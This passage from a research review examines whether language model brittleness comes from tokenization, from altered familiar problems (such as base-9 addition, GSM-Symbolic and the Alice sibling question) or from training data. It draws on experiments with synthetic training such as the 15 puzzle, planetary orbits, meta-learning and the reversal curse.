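Singh and Strouse added commas to the numbers so that they would be split into tokens from the right. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and from 84.4% to 98.9% for that of GPT-4. Unusual separators such as "#" gave similar results, which suggests that commas didn't help only because they are common in written numbers. Having more tokens to work with didn't explain the gain either, because extra spaces, or separators placed from the left, didn't produce it.

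GPT-3.5 was right only about 8% of the time when the answer had more digits than either number being added. In these cases it got the first three digits right, then almost always got the fourth one wrong. Having more carries in a sum makes addition harder for people, but it had no clear effect on GPT-3.5. When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. This shows that it could add these numbers, but the format lowered its accuracy.

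Zheng and colleagues confirmed the effect without adding any characters. They changed only where the tokenizer split the digits for Llama-3.1-8B (2024), and the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The effect shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that recent models mostly handled numbers equally well with and without separators, although Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did consistently worse with separators. Developers still haven't settled on one way to split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use up to three digits per token.

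### The same text, cut differently

Zheng and colleagues also changed how the text was split into tokens on 20 general benchmarks. A tokenizer that normally keeps "cat" whole could instead split it into "c" and "at", or into three letters, and those splits would almost never have appeared in the model's training. This is an unusually clean test of brittleness because the text looks the same to a human reader. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

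| Model | Random cuts | Single letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models with higher initial scores also kept more of their score. OLMo's loss is serious, but Qwen's is small for such a drastic change. This robustness came from instruction tuning. Base models seemed to treat the unusual splits as spelling mistakes and imitated them, producing words like "Yoou". *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) extends the test beyond English and finds that performance drops more in some languages than in others.

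Splitting text into single-letter tokens raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters only from 66.5% to 73.5%. It lowered the model's score on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and of edits to letters and words, from 68.0% to 52.7%. A model that has always worked with larger tokens may have had little training in using letters one by one.

### Models that read bytes

Another way to test whether tokenization causes the trouble is to train models without a fixed token vocabulary. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes BLT, which reads bytes and groups them into patches, using a small model's estimates of how predictable the next byte is. A large network processes the patches, and a smaller one turns the results back into bytes. H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to place the boundaries as part of its own training.

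Such models should cope better with typing errors. In the example above, "berry" is split into "b" and "erry", but the misspelling "bery" is split into "b", "er" and "y". *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that a single changed letter disturbs the sequence of tokens far more than a missing word does. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers which keep whole words together tend to be the most vulnerable.

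Both byte-model papers used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, where guessing scores 25%. They damaged the text in five ways, including dropped letters, repeated letters and random capitals. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above 25% remained on the damaged text.

| Model | Clean text | Damaged text | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B (tokens) | 79.1% | 56.9% | 59% |
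| BLT, 8B (bytes, same amount of data) | 80.6% | 64.3% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (tokens, about 16 times the data) | 80.7% | 64.3% | 71% |
| Token model, 1.3B | 58.0% | 32.3% | 22% |
| H-Net, 1.6B (bytes, same data and computation) | 62.2% | 40.9% | 43% |

Reading bytes instead of tokens removed a little over a quarter of the loss in each comparison. The token-based Llama 3.1 did as well as BLT on damaged text after training on far more data, so splitting doesn't set a fixed limit on robustness. The effect also depended on the kind of damage. Putting everything in capitals lowered the smaller token model's score by 15 points and H-Net's by less than one. When the capitals were separated by spaces, both fell to about 31%, although people can read such text. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a newer model with learned chunks scored 39.7%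 on text in capitals, against 29.6% for a token-based Llama 3.2.

BLT spelled 99.9% of words correctly, compared with 1.1% for Llama 3. But it inserted a letter in the right place only 7.6% of the time, about the same as Llama 3's 7.5%.

*Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3, a token model with 7 billion parameters, to read bytes, and included letter exercises in the further training. The byte version scored 78.6% on CUTE, up from 56.9% for the original model. Edman and Fraser point out that the token version reached 72.9% after the same further training. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from the training and a quarter from the bytes.

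The difference is larger in small models trained from scratch. After Edman and Fraser trained their models on 500 examples of each letter task, a pure byte model scored 97.5% and a token model scored 46.4%. In a smaller pair, though, the two kinds did about equally well on general benchmarks. The larger token model also ran 3.6 times as fast, which helps explain why developers still use tokens.

The choice of tokenizer seems to matter little for ordinary tasks. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) analysed versions of one network trained with 85 different tokenizers. On tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, the variation in scores between tokenizers was only 1.2 to 2.4 times the variation between repeated runs. They also warn against relying on bits per byte, the usual measure of how well byte models predict text, because it correlated only weakly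 with these scores.

### Grids written as lines

The ARC puzzles consist of coloured grids, and the difficulty is that the model receives the rows one after another. Researchers usually write each colour as a digit and start a new line for each row. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) used a format in which every cell is a single token, so cells are never merged. Even in this format, a cell's right-hand neighbour is the next token, while the cell below is 11 tokens away in a grid 10 cells wide, counting the line break, and 21 tokens away in a grid 20 cells wide. A vertical line, which is obvious to anyone looking at the grid, therefore reaches the model as a colour that recurs at a fixed interval set by the grid's width.

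*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) addressed this by giving a network each cell's horizontal and vertical position and marking the grid's borders. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) tested the effect of format on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive puzzle games. A model scored 3 of 28 points for understanding the opening screens of two games when they were written out as text, and 25 when it was given a picture and a written description of how the objects were arranged. However, the description supplied some of what the model was supposed to work out, and the score didn't measure whether the model could win the games. In the study by Beger and colleagues, o3 did far better with numbers than with pictures, so pictures alone don't guarantee an improvement.

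### Which failures splitting can explain

Splitting text into tokens can account for most of the errors in some tests. In Singh and Strouse's main addition test, adding commas to the numbers removed more than 90% of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's mistakes. Splitting could also explain much of the trouble with spelling and with finding a letter's position. For damaged text, results from byte models suggest that splitting causes roughly a quarter of the trouble, although these models also differ from token models in other parts of their design.

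But splitting can't explain why a model does well on one task and badly on another when both present the same text. In experiments by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 had trouble with reverse alphabetical order even though the tokens in the word lists were the same and only the instruction changed. Cipher shifts of 2 and 3 both turn a message into gibberish that a tokenizer cuts into odd pieces, yet GPT-4 could usually decode only the shift of 3. The letter-joining task is less clear, because a token may hide a word's second letter more than its first. Even so, o1, which also reads tokens, made almost no mistakes on it.

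Token splitting therefore probably explains only a small share of the evidence for brittleness, mostly in tasks about letters, long numbers and damaged text. It can do much less harm in puzzles that use everyday words and short numbers. Grids are the main exception among tests of abstraction, but the order of their cells matters more than how a tokenizer merges characters.

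## What happens when a familiar problem is altered?

To separate reasoning from recall, researchers take a problem that models usually solve and alter it without changing the method needed to solve it. They may swap the names and numbers, or change one assumption and state the change in the prompt. A model that has learned the general method should do about as well as before, while one that has learned the usual answers, or a method that works only under the usual conditions, should do worse.

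Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe the correct output y as a function of the input x and a "world" w, meaning the set of assumptions in force:

y = f_w(x)

Most tests change a problem's inputs, such as the numbers to be added, and keep its underlying assumptions the same. The altered tasks considered here change one of those assumptions, such as the number base. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, 36 + 27 is 63. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, it is 64. The method is still column addition, but the solver carries at nine instead of ten.

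### One changed assumption

Wu and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 1,000 two-digit additions in each of several bases and told it to think step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check that GPT-4 had understood the instruction, they asked it which number comes after a given number in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time.

They ran such checks on all 11 of their tasks. These are GPT-4's results on five of them:

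| Task (usual / altered) | Usual | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add in base 10 / base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict a program's output, with list positions counted from 0 / from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal, with normal setup / knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a set of three cards under the normal rules / one rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
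| Judge whether a conclusion follows from plausible / implausible premises | 99% | 83% | 97% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did barely better than chance on the altered version, even though it always correctly identified where the swapped pieces stood.

An altered task may also be harder in itself, but in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, as with McCoy and colleagues' ciphers, how common the task was seems to have mattered more than how difficult it was. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. Sums in base 8 have more digits still, so they should be harder, yet GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60%) than in base 9. It also did better in base 16 (74%) than in base 11 (57%). Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so those bases probably appear more often in training data.

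The study has no human scores, so it doesn't show how much accuracy people would lose when a familiar problem is altered. Wu and colleagues expect that people would also lose accuracy if they were rushed but would recover with enough time, which is plausible.

GPT-4 recovered much of its accuracy when the prompt included examples. One worked example raised its score in base 8 from 60% to 97%. In base 9, 16 examples raised it from 39% to 88%, compared with 99.9% in base 10 with the same number of examples. Its scores without examples therefore understated what it could do, but it needed examples to apply a method it already used in base 10.

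These scores are from early 2023. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, which suggests that this kind of gap has since shrunk. They used different tasks, though, so their results don't show how much of the base 9 gap remains.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, turned 100 of its test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an added fact that makes no difference to the answer. They tested 25 models, including these:

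| Model (2024) | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names and numbers in the questions lowered scores slightly, and changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. Still, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the typical new set. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions may have leaked into the training data.

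Chance could explain many of these drops. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so the margin of error for Gemma 2 9B is about eight points, as large as its drop. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors raised the problem of statistical significance in 2025. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, which they don't share.

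The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would show a drop. The new versions use somewhat larger numbers, and Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its intermediate calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. In a problem with four calculations, that difference alone would lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

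Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the average is the wrong measure, because someone who understands a problem should still solve it when only the names change. They found that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed to. These failures are a better argument for brittleness than the small drop in the average score. For the strongest models of 2024, though, the average effect had almost vanished. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and o1-mini's rose slightly.

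Adding conditions makes a problem harder, so the larger drops in accuracy that follow are not evidence of brittleness. In one original question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. Its answer is $18, and working that out takes more steps, so people would make more mistakes on it too.

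### A fact that makes no difference

The irrelevant facts lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the question includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill comes to $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues think models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication.

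The researchers also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem, each without the irrelevant fact, before asking the final question. This made little difference for some models and helped others considerably.

Some of the added facts are less clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, the difference in what the buyer pays. Both o1 models left out the donated items and got $39. A person who assumed that the donation must matter might do the same, though it's hard to excuse the kiwi answer that way. The study doesn't include human scores, so we can't tell how much people's scores would drop on the altered questions.

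This effect was smaller in stronger models but did not disappear. Phi-3-mini scored 67 points lower than on the original questions, and o1-preview scored 19 points lower. Both models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how 2026 models would do.

### Alice's brother

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used an even shorter problem: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per prompt.

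GPT-4o (2024) was right 65% of the time on average and Claude 3 Opus (2024) 43%. Most of the other models scored below 20%, and some were never right. Accuracy also varied widely between versions of the problem. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. With 60 attempts at each version, the margin of error is at most 13 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

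The researchers then asked different questions about the same family. "How many girls are there in total?" has the same answer as the original question, M + 1, and most models answered it correctly close to 100% of the time. They also did well when asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many brothers her sister has. This shows that they could add small numbers and work out from "she" that Alice is a girl.

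GPT-4's near-perfect score on one version suggests that it could look at the family from the brother's side but did so unreliably. A model that could not do this at all should fail whatever the numbers are. Nezhurina and colleagues found that weak models sometimes reached the correct number by luck, through a series of mistakes, though the better models' correct answers mostly came with correct reasoning. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised average scores, but large differences between versions remained.

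This is strong evidence of brittleness in the models of 2023 and 2024, because the changes don't make the problem harder. Few adults would find four sisters more confusing than one. The first reasoning models did not eliminate this brittleness. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Nezhurina and colleagues report that the performance of o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still fluctuated strongly on related problems.

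### Problems newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorised a problem written after its training data ended. Researchers can therefore test for contamination without altering problems, by comparing a model's scores on those from before and after that date. For example, GPT-4 scored lower on programming problems published after 2021 than on earlier ones, which The Yale Review cites as a sign of contamination.

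Older and newer benchmarks can differ in many ways besides their dates. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) therefore uses problems from two websites that had published them for years before and after September 2021, when the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo ended. The sites are Codeforces, which runs programming contests, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A site's newer problems may still be harder than its older ones.

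Results in different programming languages help separate these explanations. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java problems from before its cut-off date but only 32.8% of the later ones. For Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, its scores were low and changed little. If the later problems were just harder, those scores should have fallen too, although they had less room to fall.

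Human scores are a better check on difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam, but the models, versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, did worse. Difficulty can't easily explain the models' drop, which suggests that material from the 2024 exam had leaked into their training data.

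Contamination can persist as models improve, because a newer model has a later cut-off date and its training data may include problems that were new to GPT-4. A lower score on problems from after the cut-off date doesn't show that a model cannot reason. GPT-4o still solved about a third of the later Java problems, and that score is a better estimate of its ability than its score on the earlier ones.

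### A failure partly made by the test

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that contamination made maths benchmarks unreliable, so they used puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks, one disk at a time, from one peg to another, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

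Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models solved puzzles with few disks but began to fail at around seven or eight, and their accuracy soon fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

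Making a puzzle larger keeps its rules the same, unlike switching a sum to base 9. People would also find it difficult to make 255 moves without a mistake, so a steep fall in accuracy on larger puzzles isn't enough to show brittleness.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out a more basic error. In another of the puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the researchers had counted every attempt at it as a failure.

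Lawsen also argued that models were reaching their token limit, or stopping early to avoid a very long answer. The limit was 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded.

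In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. But they kept their conclusion, because the length limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. They also argue that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can reason its way through the puzzle.

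Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so long answers were no longer a problem, but the model still did poorly from about eight disks. On the river crossing, it did much better than the original study had suggested. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, an 11-move puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. With a boat for four, it reliably moved 100 pairs. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The reported collapse on the river crossing therefore came partly from impossible items and partly from the particular models tested.

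LeCun's compounding formula may be enough to explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake will solve eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% and 12 disks less than 2%. Accuracy collapses because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, even though the model is just as accurate on each move. This would also explain why the solution procedure didn't help, since the model would struggle to carry it out without a mistake.

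Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more exact account. They found that a formula with independent errors, like LeCun's, did not fit their data well. In their own model, small errors in how the network attends to earlier tokens build up together, and the answer goes wrong once they cross a threshold. The formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q, roughly how many kinds of wrong token compete with the right one. For q = 2, it simplifies to

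accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The curve stays nearly flat and then drops steeply, even though nothing about the model's method has changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight repetitive tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely, but was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one. The good fit shows that a sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a model was only matching patterns, though it doesn't prove that their account of the network is right.

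In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles of adjustable size. Performance again dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a certain size that depended on the puzzle. Utsho and colleagues treat abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also note that small errors at each step of the Tower of Hanoi would produce a sharp collapse.

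A system made of language models can avoid the collapse at eight disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, a task of more than a million moves, without a mistake. This doesn't show that one model working alone could do the same.

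## What do models trained on fully known data show?

Developers often keep their training data private, so some researchers train their own models on data they generate. They then know exactly what a model was trained on and can change the data while keeping the training method the same. These experiments therefore provide the most direct evidence about the claim that brittleness is inherent in learning from tokens.

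### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four frame with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, taught it to a small language model in four steps:

1. Bhatia made up a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop to mark a solved puzzle.
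2. A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million randomly scrambled boards.
3. Each solution became a sentence. Its first 16 tokens gave the starting board, the next ones named the tile that moved at each step, and a full stop ended it.
4. A GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, started from scratch and learned to predict the next token in these sentences.

The trained model plays a new board by continuing the sentence. It solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the same moves as the teacher. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion possible boards and the training data covered only a million.

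Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then lost by choosing a tile that couldn't slide. It did the same with a board that was already solved. It was confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no starting board that close. This explains why the model played almost perfectly on boards of the usual difficulty, but its accuracy fell sharply on easier ones.

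Lack of practice is only part of the explanation, though. Every solution in the training data included a board one move from the end, followed by the correct last move, and the model made that same move at the end of nearly all its test games. But in training, such a board had only appeared after a long series of moves, never as a starting board. The model apparently learned to make the move at the end of a long series, but not whenever the board requires it.

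This is a clear case of brittleness, because the model fails even though the rules stay the same and the puzzle gets easier. Bhatia reckons that a six-year-old could solve it. The result also fits Chollet and Watson's claim that success depends on a problem's familiarity, not its complexity. Anyone can calculate how rare a board is before the model plays, so a defender of the claim can't adjust the measure of novelty afterwards. But this is one model with one training set. Adding some nearly solved boards to that set would probably remove the failure, which would mean that the data caused it, not next-token prediction.

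### Written-out reasoning on new combinations

Bhatia's model wrote down only moves. Writing out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning, might help a model with unfamiliar problems, because it could solve them by combining steps it already knows. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using models with up to 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that they trained from scratch.

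The tasks used strings of letters and two operations. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Move" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The model had to apply two operations in a row and write the string after each one. It got everything right on pairs of operations from its training data. The table shows its results on new pairs.

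| Trained on | Tested on | Correct steps | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three pairs | Replace, replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three pairs | Move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace, move | Move, replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move, replace | Replace, move | 0% | 100% |

A model asked to replace the letters twice should turn ABCD into NOPQ and then back into ABCD. The models got as far as NOPQ, but then tended to move a letter, as they had in training, and answered OPQN. In the last two rows, the models followed the order they had practised, but still got the right answer because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

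The models also struggled with changes in length. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the questions, and accuracy fell as they made more changes. This is weaker evidence of brittleness, because deleting a letter or the name of an operation can change the problem itself.

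They support their account with a formula, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data.

B is the largest possible error on one item, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The formula only sets a ceiling on the error. For a pair of operations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1, so the ceiling is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The formula is therefore consistent with both failure and a perfect score on new combinations, so the case for brittleness rests on the experiments.

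Further training on about 0.015% of the unseen cases was enough for a model to learn the new combinations quickly. Zhao and colleagues see this as more evidence that models depend on patterns seen in training. It also suggests that the models had learned both operations and lacked only practice in combining them freely. Their training included only two operations and at most three pairs, which gave little evidence that the second step was independent of the first.

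### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Sutskever argued in 2023 that predicting text well requires understanding the reality behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a version of this idea on planetary motion, where the reality behind the data is a known law.

A transformer (the type of network used in nearly all large language models) with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. The positions were written as tokens, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 intervals. On solar systems that were not in its training data, the model's predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

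Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton went further and explained them by a force,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had acquired this law should need only a little extra training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it some, then had a program search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they instead used a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

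A second experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests that next-token training can teach a network which moves are legal without teaching it the exact board. Networks learned to predict moves from records of games, and their top choice was legal about 90% of the time. When trained further to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Next-token prediction does not directly reward a network for telling apart two boards that allow the same next moves.

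A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the orbit failure to the tokens. When training starts, the tokens for two neighbouring positions are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn from data which positions are close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, Vafa and colleagues' model had only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

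Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to make the network robust to its own small errors. The network then predicted orbits more accurately than one using tokens, but it used Kepler's method. The researchers could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, and the force less well (R² of about 0.9). When they gave the network only the last two positions instead of 100, they could read off the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999).

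However, the network that saw 100 positions made the better long-range predictions. In this case, training for accuracy alone favoured the ellipse over the law, which counts against Sutskever's argument. Liu and colleagues' result is also easier to achieve than the one Vafa and colleagues looked for. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a fixed sun and showed that information about the force was present inside the network, but not that the network would use it in a new task.

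### Practice in learning new words

In all these experiments the rules stayed the same throughout training. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed them all the time. Meta-learning means training a network on a long series of small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning. Their version worked like this:

1. A program invents a small grammar. Some made-up words stand for colours, and others do something to the words around them, such as repeating or reversing.
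2. The network receives 14 examples of phrases with their colour sequences, together with a new phrase to translate.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make the target sequence more probable, using the same cross-entropy loss as a language model.
4. The next grammar gives the words new meanings, so remembering the old ones is no help.

After training the network on 100,000 of these grammars, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on a new one. In one version of the test, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red. The correct answer for "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green, because "kiki" puts the part after it first.

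The 25 adults who took the test gave the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network was an ordinary transformer with only 1.4 million parameters.

On an older test, a network sees the command "jump" once and must then use it in phrases like "jump around right twice". A transformer with standard training got 99.3% of the commands wrong, compared with 0.2% for one trained with meta-learning. Both predicted the output token by token, and they differed mainly in their training tasks. This is strong evidence that next-token prediction doesn't prevent a network from combining words it has just learned.

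The model matched people partly because its training answers included typical human mistakes at about the rate people made them. The scores also come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The model from that run could do better than people, getting every answer right when it always gave its most probable response.

More seriously, the network still failed on anything too far from its training. On the older tests, it failed every item that needed longer outputs or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new grammar resembles those the network practised on, even if the phrases are new. The training had probably just extended the curve to cover a whole family of grammars, as someone who shares Chollet's view could argue. But the network could now learn unfamiliar words from a few examples, which is much of what critics said such networks couldn't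 do.

A later study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, found similar results with colours and animals. After meta-learning, networks could handle combinations that were missing from the examples. Like people, they did better when the examples were grouped than when they were mixed.

### A fact learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure in models given extra training on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When prompted with the description, these models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). Left-to-right training on such a sentence rewards the model for predicting the film from the name, but never the name from the film.

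The reversal curse persists in small models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found accuracy near 0% on reversed questions after ordinary next-token training. When they trained Gemma 3 4B (2025) to write out each sentence in full after seeing a copy with some words hidden, it correctly answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell back to zero if the name was never among the hidden words. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts.

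Changing the data can also reduce the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about the reversed fact. With the same next-token objective, a billion-parameter model went from almost no correct answers to 50%. This undermines the view that the curse is inherent in left-to-right models, although half the answers were still wrong. These experiments don't show how strongly the curse affects the leading models of 2026. The curse also concerns facts stored in a model's weights, and Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models use information in the prompt much more flexibly.

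### Symbols inside the network

A network could pass or fail these tests for many reasons, so some researchers look for abstract rules in its internal activity. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B (2024) in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied patterns like "cat dog cat, pen cup", where the next word should be "pen" because the third word in each group repeats the first.

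They identified three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. Heads in the early layers turn the words into something like the variables A and B, depending on which words match. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, in this case A. Later heads then find the word that A stands for. Because the middle heads work on variables, the same mechanism can handle words that have never appeared together.

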